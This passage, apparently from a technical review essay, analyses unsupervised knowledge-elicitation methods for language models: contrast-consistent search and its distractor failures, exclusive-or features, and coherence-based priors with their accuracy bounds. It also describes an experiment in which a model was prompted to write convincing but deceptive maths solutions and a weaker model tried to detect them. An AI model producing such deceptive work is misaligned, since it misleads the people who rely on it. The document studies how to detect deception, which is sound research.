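The method in the last row avoids the correction. If we exchange the two outputs of a pair instead of subtracting each from one, the averaged prediction still becomes $1 - \tilde p$. The original loss doesn't change, because neither of its terms depends on the order of the outputs. Exchanging the outputs in just those pairs where $f_p$ and $g$ disagree therefore proves the theorem for the loss that Burns and colleagues used. The label swap is the special case in which we exchange the outputs of every pair.

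The answer fails to flip only when the averaged prediction is exactly 0.5, because one minus 0.5 is also 0.5. The published proof does not account for such ties, but a trained probe will almost never produce one.

### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice by adding a feature to the data that had nothing to do with truth. They used Chinchilla-70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, and a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. In each contrast pair, one version ended by calling the review's sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". They appended "Banana" to both versions for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both versions for the rest.

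They took the activations at the end of the text from layer 30 of the model's 80 layers, and trained CCS probes with the corrected loss from 50 random starts. They also ran PCA and k-means, which sorts the difference vectors into two clusters. All three methods classified the sentiment well without the extra words, but accuracy dropped to 50%, which is chance, when the words were added. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the appended word instead. A substantial number of the CCS probes also identified the word, with 100% accuracy, while the others seem to have found neither the word nor the sentiment.

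The activations still contained information about sentiment. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted them along the top three principal components, the reviews grouped mainly by the appended word but also, less clearly, by sentiment.

The random words didn't always mislead the methods. On a dataset about the topics of short texts, the top principal component matched the right answer even with the words present. PCA and k-means still did well on it, and CCS sometimes found the truth and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model tuned to follow instructions, was also less affected by the words. We would expect these results if the outcome depends on the relative size of the features.

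In a more realistic experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on the sentiment of reviews and added, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment, though with T5-FLAN-XXL the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

### What a linear probe can express

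The main reply to the theorems is that they concern probes that can compute any function of the text, whereas CCS trains a linear probe. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a linear probe may be unable to express an arbitrary labeling and that training may not find it. In *Discussion: Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge* (2023), a post that accompanies the paper, they add that the burden of proof should fall on those who make this reply, since nobody has shown that linear probes should be expected to find knowledge rather than many other things.

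That seems right for anyone who wants to rely on CCS where people can't check the answers. Still, the theorems refute an argument for CCS, but they don't show that CCS fails. If it works, the reason must be its inductive biases, meaning whatever makes training end at one solution rather than another that fits equally well.

Linearity rules out almost no labelings on a small dataset. Suppose we have $n$ pairs and activation vectors with $D$ dimensions. After CCS subtracts the averages, the "Yes" vectors add up to zero, and so do the "No" vectors. If the vectors satisfy no other linear relation, we can find a $\theta$ that gives the $2n$ texts any scores we like, as long as the scores also add up to zero within each half. For any labeling with at least one "Yes" and one "No", we can therefore give the "Yes" versions scores that have the right signs and add up to zero, and give the "No" versions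 the opposite scores. As we scale up $\theta$, the loss approaches zero.

This requires only that $2n - 2 \le D$. The activation vectors of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, have 5,120 dimensions, so a linear probe could fit nearly any labeling of 2,500 pairs.

However, such a probe would only have memorized its training data. If the labels came from coin tosses, it would do no better than chance on new questions. It would also need large weights along directions in which the activations barely vary, and training that starts with a short $\theta$ is unlikely to produce them. This objection doesn't apply to the Banana probes, since training from many starting points reached the same simple feature. It is therefore more useful to ask which features a linear probe can pick up without memorizing.

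### The exclusive-or condition

A probe that only detected the word "Banana" would have a very high CCS loss. Both versions of a question end in the same word, so the probe would give them the same output, and the consistency term would be 1 for every pair. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised this objection in the comments on the post. Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that the probe must instead have learned the exclusive-or (XOR) of the appended word and the answer. The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is true.

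The probe in Theorem 1 has this form too. Its output is $h$ for one answer and $1-h$ for the other. For the film reviews, with $h = 1$ for "Banana", it has to produce these outputs:

| Appended word | Answer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 0 |
| Shed | positive | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 1 |

A linear probe can't do this if the activations encode the two words only along separate directions. Its score would then be a constant plus one contribution from the appended word and one from the answer. The first and last scores would have the same sum as the middle two, because each pair of rows contains every word once. But the first and last scores would both have to be above the cutoff and the middle two below it, which is impossible.

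A linear probe can return an arbitrary feature $h$ of the questions with a low loss only if the model also linearly encodes the exclusive-or of $h$ and the answer, because such a probe is itself a linear readout of that exclusive-or.

This also tells us what the size $b$ in the two-feature model stands for. Let $h_i = \pm 1$ be the appended word and $w = \pm 1$ the answer, and suppose the activations are

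$$\phi = \beta\, h_i\, e_1 + \alpha\, w\, e_2 + \gamma\, h_i w\, e_3 + \dots$$

where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The first term is the same in both halves, so it cancels when we take the difference. Subtracting the averages removes the second term. The third term leaves $2\gamma h_i e_3$, so $b = 2\gamma$. It makes no difference how strongly the model represents "Banana" itself, which is $\beta$. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find the most prominent feature of the activations, but more precisely they find the feature whose exclusive-or with the answer is most prominent.

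An answer about a review's sentiment is correct if it matches the sentiment, so the probe that CCS is supposed to find also computes an exclusive-or, up to a reversal of its output. This exclusive-or is obviously useful to a model, whereas the exclusive-or of "Banana" and "positive" has no obvious use. Checking whether the answer matches Alice's opinion is also useful. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have detected only whether the same word appeared twice, without tracking anyone's beliefs.

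### Do models encode useless exclusive-ors?

Marks thought LLMs didn't represent XORs of arbitrary features, and ran experiments to prove Shah wrong. He concluded in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) that Shah was right.

He used statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then took activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the final period and trained linear probes, with labels, on 80% of the data. On the other 20%, a probe for the exclusive-or of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation" was perfectly or almost perfectly accurate, as were the probes for every other exclusive-or he tried. One variation, which used the words "true" and "banana", is close to the case in dispute.

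In another variation, Marks split the statements into negated and non-negated ones and subtracted each group's average from its members, which resembles what CCS does to its data. A linear probe could then no longer detect negation, but it could still detect the exclusive-or of negation and "Alice".

These directions were fairly weak. Negation appeared along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, but their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth onward.

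A commenter on the post had trouble replicating the result. On another model, with product reviews that began with "Alice" or "Bob", probes for the sentiment and the name each had over 90% accuracy, but probes for the exclusive-or reached 75% at most. That model may not encode the exclusive-or at all. Even when a model encodes two features only separately, a linear probe can get three of the four combinations right, for instance by computing "or" instead of "exclusive-or", which gives 75% accuracy if the combinations are equally common. This can't explain Marks's nearly perfect probes, but his evidence comes mainly from one model and quite simple features.

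It is also unclear why a model would encode these combinations. Shah suggested that they are useful because, with separate directions for two features and their exclusive-or, later layers can compute any true/false function of the two features linearly. He described the idea that this happens in general as speculation.

Alternatively, they may arise as a side effect of other computation. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove a theorem that makes this plausible. Take a layer of neurons with random weights, and inputs that are each 0 or 1, with only a few equal to 1 at a time. If the number of neurons is at least of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, then with high probability one can linearly read off the "and" of every pair of inputs to within an error of $\varepsilon$. Since

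$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2\,(a \wedge b)$$

a later layer that also has access to $a$ and $b$ can read off their exclusive-or to within $2\varepsilon$. No training is necessary.

Marks tested whether chance was enough in LLaMA by shuffling the weights within each parameter array and repeating his experiments, and concluded that it was not. He favored the explanation that the trained model computes many useful features that happen to correlate slightly with combinations such as "and", and that a probe can add up these weak signals. Another commenter found that random networks encoded exclusive-ors only when their input contained many copies of each feature. Real models may have such redundancy, so the question remains open.

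### Why weak exclusive-ors can still mislead CCS

If models encoded every exclusive-or as strongly as the original features, ordinary probes trained with labels would often fail. Suppose we train a probe for feature $a$ on data in which another feature $b$ always equals $+1$. On these data $a$ and the product $ab$ are identical, so the probe uses both. Let the model encode $a$ with strength $A$ and $ab$ with strength $C$, along orthogonal directions. A probe that points from the average of one class to the average of the other gives scores proportional to

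$$a\,(A^2 + C^2) \;\text{ when } b = +1, \qquad a\,(A^2 - C^2) \;\text{ when } b = -1$$

If $C = A$, the second score is zero and the probe is useless on the new data. As Marks notes, labeled probes often still work on somewhat different data, so $C$ must usually be smaller than $A$.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) found a possible reason in a toy network trained to compute the "and" of every pair of 100 inputs. A linear readout of its neurons can produce any true/false function of two inputs, but an exclusive-or requires significantly larger weights than a single input does. In his example, the weight vector for the exclusive-or is more than twice as long. Most methods that penalize large weights will therefore favor the single input.

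This protects labeled probes but does little for CCS. Taking differences within pairs and subtracting the averages removes the strongly encoded original features. The features that remain are mostly exclusive-ors with the answer, and truth is one of them. A useless exclusive-or then only has to be stronger than truth, even if it is weaker than "Banana" or "positive". In his exchange with Marks, Shah likewise predicted that labeled probes would find the original feature in most cases, but would find the exclusive-or once normalization had removed the original.

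The number of rivals could also be much larger than Burns and colleagues hoped. If a model encodes $K$ features of the questions and the exclusive-or of each with the answer, those $K$ exclusive-ors reverse within every pair. If it also encodes exclusive-ors of the answer with several features at once, there may be as many as $2^K$. Shah thought these higher combinations were probably much weaker or absent. Marks thought one might cope with rivals such as "true according to Alice", but not with every true/false function of every feature. He would feel better about CCS if these directions turned out not to matter in practice.

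He also pointed out that exclusive-ors could explain some of the successes of 2022. A review that contains "awesome" is probably positive, so the exclusive-or of "contains awesome" and "ends in positive" is a good predictor of a wrong answer. A small model could do well on this task by combining many such word-level features, without representing whether the statement is true. A probe that relied on these features would fail on reviews that use the words ironically.

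A better normalization might remove the rivals. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the problem that, once the answer word is gone, the next most salient feature may not be knowledge. Its method sorts the activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately. In the model above, this works if the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed". Within the "Banana" cluster, the term $\gamma h_i w$ equals $+\gamma$ in every "positive" version and $-\gamma$ in every "negative" one, so subtracting the averages removes it.

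But if the clusters happened to separate positive reviews from negative ones, the same step would remove the truth. Shah had already noted that truth and the distracting feature have the same form, so it is unclear how more normalization could remove one without removing the other. Someone who already knows which feature is the distraction can choose clusters that remove it, but CCS is meant for cases where nobody knows which feature that is.

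## The case that a pretrained model makes the truth the most predictable labeling

Any labeling can reach the optimal CCS loss because the loss scores each question separately. A pretrained language model can connect the questions because it gives some combinations of answers a much higher probability than others. If the true combination has the highest probability, the most probable labeling is the truth. In Qiu and colleagues' theory of this idea, the model supplies a prior, which is a probability distribution over whole labelings, fixed before seeing any trusted label. They prove accuracy bounds for methods that combine such a prior with trusted labels. They only conjecture that one can drop the separate accuracy term and maximize coherence alone.

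### Coherence as joint probability

Number the questions from 1 to $n$ and let $y_i$ be the label of question $i$. The coherence of a labeling $y$ is

$$\chi(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each term is the log-probability the model gives to a label when the prompt contains the earlier questions and their labels. If the order of the questions doesn't matter, the sum is the log of the joint probability of all the labels, $\log_2 P(y_1, \dots, y_n)$.

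The order makes no difference if the model satisfies the chain rule, which requires for any two labels that

$$P(y_1)\,P(y_2 \mid y_1) = P(y_2)\,P(y_1 \mid y_2)$$

and that the same holds after any earlier labels. A Bayesian learner satisfies this rule, because both sides are the probability of the two labels together. A language model might not. Suppose it gives "A is True" a probability of 0.8 and then "B is False" 0.9, but in the other order gives "B is False" 0.7 and then "A is True" 0.95. The same two labels have a coherence of −0.47 bits in one order and −0.59 in the other. Over thousands of questions, such differences could exceed the differences between labelings. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear how well the rule holds in practice, and treat it as a first approximation because in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, resembles Bayesian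 inference.

The accuracy bounds below do not need the chain rule, as long as we fix the order of the questions in advance. The probabilities of all the labelings still add up to one, which is all the proof uses.

Coherence can also be understood as data compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, can write down a message of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A labeling's description length, the number of bits needed to write it down using the model's predictions, is therefore $-\chi(y)$, rounded up, so the most coherent labeling has the shortest description. If a model treats 100,000 yes/no questions as coin tosses, every labeling takes 100,000 bits. If it gives each true label a probability of 99% after seeing the earlier true labels, the true labeling takes about 1,450 bits.

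Coherence includes the bits needed to encode the choice of pattern, which ICM's mutual predictability leaves out. If a model gives "all True" a probability of 0.99 and "all False" 0.01, encoding them takes 0.01 bits and 6.6 bits respectively, although both have the maximum mutual predictability. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two scores nearly agree when there are many weakly related questions, since later labels then add little to what the earlier ones predict. But even when the scores are close, they can rank different labelings highest. Qiu and colleagues also point to a similar dispute in philosophy over whether beliefs may all support one another at once, which some philosophers consider circular.

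To find coherent labelings, they use Gibbs sampling. They pick a question at random, draw a new label from the model's predictions given all the other labels, and repeat. Write $y_{-i}$ for the other labels, and let $y'$ differ from $y$ only at question $i$. Under the chain rule,

$$\chi(y') - \chi(y) = \log_2 \frac{P(y'_i \mid y_{-i})}{P(y_i \mid y_{-i})}$$

so predictions that condition on all the other labels are enough to compare the joint probabilities of neighboring labelings. In the long run, the sampler visits each labeling with a frequency proportional to $2^{\beta\chi(y)}$, where $\beta$ is a number we choose, and larger values concentrate the search on the most coherent labelings.

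Under the chain rule, ICM is also closer to coherence than its formula suggests. At each step, it proposes the most probable label given the others, and switching to that label can never lower the joint probability.

### What the bounds guarantee with trusted labels

Suppose we have trusted labels for $N$ questions drawn at random from the whole set. Many labelings will match these labels by luck, so a perfect match is weak evidence that a labeling is correct if we searched through all $2^n$ of them. The standard remedy is to subtract from each labeling's score a penalty that grows with its description length.

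Let $C(y) = -\chi(y)$ be the cost of a labeling in bits, $\alpha(y)$ its accuracy on all the questions and $\hat\alpha(y)$ its accuracy on the trusted ones. By Theorem 5.2, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every labeling satisfies

$$|\alpha(y) - \hat\alpha(y)| \le \varepsilon(y), \qquad \varepsilon(y) = \sqrt{\frac{2C(y) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

(The main text of the paper has a minus sign before $\log_2(1/\delta)$, which would make the bound tighter the more certainty we demand. The appendix has the correct plus sign.)

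An elementary argument shows where this comes from. For a single labeling fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of sample averages, limits the probability that $\hat\alpha$ exceeds $\alpha$ by more than $\varepsilon$ to $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. We can allow a total failure probability of $\delta$ and give each labeling the share $\delta\, 2^{-C(y)}$. The shares add up to $\delta$, because the numbers $2^{-C(y)}$ are the prior probabilities. Setting $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$ equal to this share gives

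$$\varepsilon(y) = \sqrt{\frac{C(y)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

which is somewhat smaller than the penalty in the theorem. The argument works for any prior, including a terrible one. A bad prior doesn't make the theorem false, but it makes the true labeling expensive and the bound useless.

Now choose the labeling $\hat y$ that maximizes $\hat\alpha(y) - \varepsilon(y)$. The true labeling $t$ matches every trusted label, so it scores $1 - \varepsilon(t)$, and the winner must score at least as much. By Theorem 5.2, its accuracy on all the questions is then at least $1 - \varepsilon(t)$ too. Proposition 5.4 states a weaker version that counts the penalty twice:

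$$\alpha(\hat y) \ge 1 - 2\varepsilon(t) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = 2C(t) + \log_2 e$$

Qiu and colleagues call $G$ the optimality gap. It measures how improbable the truth is under the prior, and it is the only quantity in the bound that depends on the model.

The table gives the guaranteed accuracy for 100,000 questions, 10,000 trusted labels and a 5% failure probability. The second column is the geometric average of the probability the model must assign to each true label, given the earlier true labels, for the true labeling to have the value in the first column.

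| Cost of the true labeling | Average probability of a true label | Proposition 5.4 | Theorem 5.2 used directly | Elementary argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 99.93% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 bits | 99.3% | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 bits | 93.3% | below 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

For yes/no questions, a guarantee of 0.37 is uninformative, since coin tosses would be right half the time. The other two columns still give a meaningful guarantee at 1,000 bits, but none of the three does at 10,000 bits, even though this model predicts true labels quite well. The total is the number of bits needed to encode all 100,000 true labels, so a small uncertainty about each one adds up to more than the trusted labels can offset. For Theorem 5.2 to guarantee more than 50%, we need roughly four trusted labels for each of those bits.

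These bounds therefore don't apply to unsupervised methods, which have no trusted labels, so $N$ is zero. Ten thousand trusted labels are also useful without any theory of coherence. If we use them to check one fixed labeling, such as the model's own first answers, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit on its true accuracy that is only 1.2 percentage points below the measured accuracy (again with a 5% failure probability). The prior lets us search through many labelings and still trust the result.

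Two conditions are easy to violate in the situations that motivate this research. The trusted questions must be a random sample of all the questions, so trusted labels for only easy questions give no guarantee about the hard ones. We must also fix the prior before we draw the trusted labels. If we train the model on these labels and use the same ones to compute $\hat\alpha$, the proof no longer applies, because the model can memorize the sample and make almost any labeling that agrees with it look predictable and accurate. Splitting the labels into one set for training and one for checking avoids this problem.

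### What the optimality theorem adds

Since the bound depends on how improbable the prior makes the truth, we would like to know which prior to use. Theorem 5.5 addresses this for a true labeling drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$. It is easier to read when there is just one true labeling. For very small $\delta$, it then says roughly that

$$\alpha(\hat y) \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}} - C(t)\sqrt{\frac{2}{N\log_2(1/\delta)}}$$

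Only the last term depends on the prior, and it is smallest when the prior gives the truth the highest probability. In the general version, the sum of the entropy of $\mathcal{D}$ and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\mathcal{D}$ to the prior replaces $C(t)$. This divergence measures how many extra bits we spend by encoding draws from $\mathcal{D}$ with the prior instead of with $\mathcal{D}$ itself. The best prior is therefore the closest available approximation to $\mathcal{D}$. (The published statement adds the entropy to the bound where the proof subtracts it, but this doesn't affect which prior is best.)

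The theorem requires $\log_2(1/\delta)$ to be much larger than the number of bits needed to encode the labeling. If the true labeling needs $C(t) = 100$ bits, we might take $\log_2(1/\delta) = 1{,}000$, a failure probability of about $10^{-301}$. With 10,000 trusted labels, the first penalty is 0.45 and the second, which depends on the prior, is 0.04. The ratio of the second penalty to the first is always $C(t)/\log_2(1/\delta)$, so the choice of prior makes little difference to the bound wherever the theorem applies.

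Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that the result concerns a worst-case lower bound rather than typical performance. A prior that maximizes a lower bound need not maximize accuracy. They also say they have not established the optimality claim empirically. Doing so would require comparing coherence with other regularizers (penalties that keep a method from fitting its data too closely) on the same task with the same computing budget.

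This theorem does not prove that we should use a pretrained model as the prior. The theory defines accuracy as agreement with labelings drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, which is concentrated on the truth if the trusted labels are true. But pretraining fits a model to the distribution of internet text, which also contains errors, fiction and disagreements. A pretrained model may still be the best prior we have, because most ways of getting facts wrong are rare in text.

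*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025), a different formal account, starts from the idea that a model's internal consistency is a measurable proxy for its quality. It treats self-improvement as a constrained optimization problem and shows that a natural solution, which guards against the worst case, cannot yield an improvement in general.

### The conjecture about coherence alone

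In practice, people who run Gibbs sampling or ICM maximize a score without a separate term for accuracy on trusted labels. Conjecture 5.9 is that maximizing such a score can be asymptotically equivalent to the penalized search of Proposition 5.4, for a suitable number of unlabeled questions.

The heuristic argument begins with an exact identity. Let $b$ be the labels of $N$ questions on which we have already trained the model and $a$ a possible labeling of $M$ new questions. By the rules of probability,

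$$\log_2 P(a \mid b) + \log_2 P(b) = \log_2 P(a) + \log_2 P(b \mid a)$$

Since $b$ is fixed, the new labels that are most coherent under the trained model are those that maximize $\log_2 P(a) + \log_2 P(b \mid a)$. The first term favors new labels with a short description, and the second favors new labels from which a model could have predicted the old ones. This resembles the objective in Proposition 5.4, which also trades accuracy on trusted labels against description length. Getting from one objective to the other takes two approximations, neither of which has a proof.

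Qiu and colleagues replace the log-probability of the trusted labels with a linear function of accuracy, so that each error lowers it by the same number of bits, $c$. They support this with a simple statistical model (naive Bayes) and with the observation that the loss of language models changes by only about a factor of two over most of training. But the loss can differ a lot between errors. It is 1.3 bits if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.4, and 20 bits if that probability is one in a million.

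The other approximation deals with the penalty, which is linear in the description length under coherence but a square root in Proposition 5.4. The argument chooses $M$ so that both objectives make the same tradeoff at the optimum, which gives

$$M \approx \frac{c^2}{4r}\,N$$

where $r$ is the average cost of a new label in bits. With $c = 3$ and $r = 0.3$, for example, 10,000 trusted labels call for 75,000 new questions. This assumes that the best accuracy we can reach for a given $r$ does not depend on $M$, and that it has diminishing returns as $r$ grows. Even then, the calculation only shows that the two objectives have slope zero at the same place. Subtracting a square root can turn a maximum into a minimum, so the argument would also have to exclude that.

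The dependence on $M$ matters in practice because, when there are too many new questions, coherence gives too little weight to the trusted labels. Qiu and colleagues warn that the damage to accuracy can be arbitrarily large when the new questions are concentrated in an area that the training data barely covers. Questions that no human can answer are probably in such areas.

A proof of the conjecture would also not remove the need for supervision, because the prior still contains the labels $b$. For someone with no trusted labels, the pretraining text would have to take the place of those labels. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) states in its abstract that self-improvement cannot create information that is not already in the model, and can only bring out information that is not used in the model's first answers.

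### Why the most coherent labeling can be less accurate

Suppose the prior is perfect, in that its probabilities correctly express everything we know. The most coherent labeling can still have a lower expected accuracy than another one. An example that Qiu and colleagues use to illustrate coherence shows this. There are two questions, which sauce someone uses for burgers and which for fries, and the prior gives these joint probabilities:

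| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayo for both is the most coherent pair of answers, at −1.74 bits, compared with −2.51 for mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries. But its expected accuracy is lower, at 0.30 compared with 0.35, because mayo has a probability of 0.30 on each question, while mustard and ketchup each have a probability of 0.35 on theirs.

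Maximizing joint probability gives the best chance of getting *every* answer right, which is 0.30 for mayo and 0.175 for the other pair. Maximizing expected accuracy instead means choosing the most probable answer to each question separately.

The gap can be much larger with more questions. Suppose a model puts 99.9% of its probability on a distribution in which 100 answers are independent and each is "True" with probability 0.9. It puts the remaining 0.1% on the single labeling in which all 100 answers are "False". Then "all True" has a joint probability of about 0.000027 and "all False" about 0.001, so "all False" is the most coherent labeling. Its expected accuracy under the model's own probabilities is about 10%, compared with 90% for "all True". "All False" has the highest joint probability because its 0.1% is concentrated on one labeling, while the other 99.9% is spread over 2^100 labelings.

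In this example, a more thorough search for coherence gives worse results. In the long run, Gibbs sampling with $\beta = 1$ would visit "all False" only 0.1% of the time, and taking the most frequent answer to each question would recover "all True". But a large $\beta$ would make the sampler settle on "all False".

We can now say what uniqueness would require. The true labeling is the only optimum of coherence exactly when

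$$P(t) > P(y) \quad \text{for every labeling } y \ne t$$

For yes/no questions, this implies that the model gives each true label more than 50% probability when all the other labels in the prompt are true. But that condition only rules out labelings that differ from the truth in one label. For example, "all True" and "all False" both satisfy it when a model assigns probability only to labelings in which all labels agree. For the truth to be the unique optimum, the inequality must hold for all $2^n - 1$ false labelings, including those that change thousands of labels.

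The truth can have a short code length without being the most predictable labeling. If its code length is 100 bits, its probability is $2^{-100}$, so almost $2^{100}$ other labelings could be more probable. In the bounds above, the trusted labels eliminate the inaccurate ones among them. Without further information, only a code length below one bit would guarantee that the truth is the most probable labeling, because its probability would then exceed 1/2. No realistic model assigns that much probability to a single labeling of a large set of questions.

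Qiu and colleagues suggest a weaker condition: the truth should take fewer bits to encode than a labeling drawn from the prior takes on average. This doesn't guarantee that the truth is the single most coherent labeling. Suppose the truth has probability 0.3, one false labeling has 0.4 and thirty others have 0.01 each. The truth takes 1.7 bits and the average is 3.0, so the condition holds, but the most coherent labeling is false. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a pretrained prior singles out one labeling, though they expect the knowledge gained in pretraining to make most of the coherent but false labelings improbable.

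### Experiments on coherence and accuracy

The most direct test is whether true answers fit together better than false ones. Qiu and colleagues sorted applied mathematics problems from the HARDMath benchmark into groups of about five related problems. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions for some groups and "incorrect but convincing" solutions for others. The judge was Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, far too small to follow the mathematics.

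When they added up the log-probabilities that the judge gave to each solution separately, the deceptive solutions scored *higher*. They then computed how much more probable the solutions were together than separately, a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(y) = \chi(y) - \sum_i \log_2 P(y_i)$$

The honest solutions scored higher on this measure. The proposed explanation is that a deceptive argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, which makes it plausible on its own but improbable when considered alongside related solutions.

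This is encouraging, because by comparing solutions a weak model could detect something it missed when it evaluated them one by one. But coherence is the sum of PMI and the solutions' separate log-probabilities, and those log-probabilities were higher for the deceptive solutions. The experiment therefore supports PMI as a signal of honesty but doesn't show that the honest solutions have the higher joint probability, as the theory would need. The deceptive solutions also came from a prompt, and Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the signal would detect deception that arises naturally or through adversarial training.

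A second experiment tests whether the search for coherence makes answers more accurate. It used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. Each run started with the model's own answers to 100 questions. In each of 40 rounds, the procedure put a random share $\gamma$ of the current answers into the prompt as examples and had the model answer the remaining questions again. They repeated this 100 times with different random seeds and sets of questions. A rerun also measured accuracy on 200 held-out questions that never appeared among the examples. Here are the results for $\gamma = 0.25$:

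| | Start | Round 40 | Best round of the average run | Average of each run's best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, same 100 questions | 24.9% | 35.6% | not reported | 45.9% |
| Rerun, same 100 questions | 23.3% | 44.9% | 45.7% | 56.2% |
| Rerun, held-out questions | 30.5% | 38.1% | 39.3% | 46.6% |

The most informative result is the gain of about eight percentage points on held-out questions, which rose to nine to ten points for the other values of $\gamma$. The procedure therefore does more than adjust the answers to one set of questions. However, Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with a different prompt, so the starting accuracy was well below what the model can do. Part of the gain may come from having worked examples in the prompt, whether or not they form a coherent set.

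In the first experiment, accuracy fell from an average of 45.9% in each run's best round to 35.6% in the late rounds. Picking the best round of each run favors lucky rounds, which exaggerates any later decline. In the rerun, which had the same setup, accuracy fell by less than one point on average after the best round and ended nine points higher than in the first experiment. It is therefore hard to say how much of the original decline was real.

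The preliminary runs provide better evidence of collapse. When the model saw only the current answers as examples, some runs collapsed into a narrow range of outputs, and results varied much more between seeds. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the sampler moved toward answers with high coherence and low accuracy. In the reported experiments, they therefore drew each new answer, with equal probability, either from the model with the current examples or from the model with its initial prompt. This helped, but their proof of convergence to coherent labelings does not cover the modified procedure. If their suspicion is right, maximizing coherence alone would have been less accurate on these questions than compromising with the model's first answers.

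They compared three kinds of Qwen3 models as priors, at several sizes: base models trained only to predict text, chat models further trained on human preferences, and reasoning models trained on tasks with checkable answers. Each one scored the coherence of answers that eight other models gave to open-ended research questions. They then correlated these scores with the eight models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The three kinds did about equally well at small sizes. As size increased, the correlation trended most favorably for base models, followed by reasoning models and then chat models.

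This fits the theory's recommendation to use the prior closest to the data, assuming that training on human preferences moves a model away from the data. But the ratings measure what people like rather than what is true, and a correlation across eight models can change a lot when one of them changes.

In the last experiment, which tested style rather than accuracy, Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis contained the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers describe this setup as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results in the same direction. The answers became more uniform, as one would expect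 from a search for coherence, but they converged on the minority style, so starting out in the majority was not enough for a pattern to spread.

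## The case that a consistent falsehood is as predictable as the truth

A pretrained model can favor the truth over scattered errors but have no way to favor it over a single falsehood applied consistently. Both points follow from description length. Any predictive model can serve as a compressor, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) recall in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, and the most coherent labeling is the one the model compresses best.

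### What errors cost

This example has 1,000 mathematics questions, each with one right answer and eight plausible wrong ones, and each rule for generating answers takes 200 bits to state. The numbers are invented, but the differences between the rows do not depend much on them.

| Labeling | What we have to write down | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All answers correct | the true rule | 200 |
| 100 answers wrong at random | the true rule, which questions are wrong (464 bits), which wrong answer each gets (300 bits) | 964 |
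| All answers from one false rule | the false rule | about 200 |
| Answers from two false rules, mixed at random | both rules, which rule applies to each question (1,000 bits) | about 1,400 |

With 2,000 questions and the same error rate, the extra length needed to describe the random errors would double. The difference in length between the true rule and the false rule would stay the same, because we state each rule only once. Either rule can be the shorter one. The false rule $a(b+c) = ab + c$ may well be shorter than the true rule $a(b+c) = ab + ac$, because it leaves out a multiplication.

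The same thing happens with a prior learned from text. Suppose 1% of sources answer yes/no questions correctly, 2% follow one false doctrine and 97% guess. If a model treats the answers to 20 questions as all coming from one source, it gives the true labeling a probability of about 0.01, the doctrine's labeling about 0.02, and any labeling that only guessers produce less than one in a million. The truth is about 11,000 times as probable as any of those guessed labelings, even though guessers are 97 times as common as accurate sources, because the guessers' probability is spread over about a million labelings. But the doctrine's labeling is twice as probable as the truth, because its followers also all give the same answers and are twice as common as accurate sources.

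### Training on contradictory answers

The preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training by itself makes a model favor correct answers. Most of the evidence comes from small models trained on formal mathematics, so we can learn more from it about a possible mechanism than about the models people use. In the latest revision, Krestnikov withdrew several claims from the first version, including the most striking one.

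He trained transformers with 3.5 to 86 million parameters from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as $6x + 15 - 4x = 2x + 11$. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as $a(b+c) = ab + c$.

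To measure the preference, he listed every wrong solution $f_1, \dots, f_m$ that the error generator could have produced for a problem. The aggregate share of the correct solution $c$ is

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(c)}{P(c) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} P(f_j)}$$

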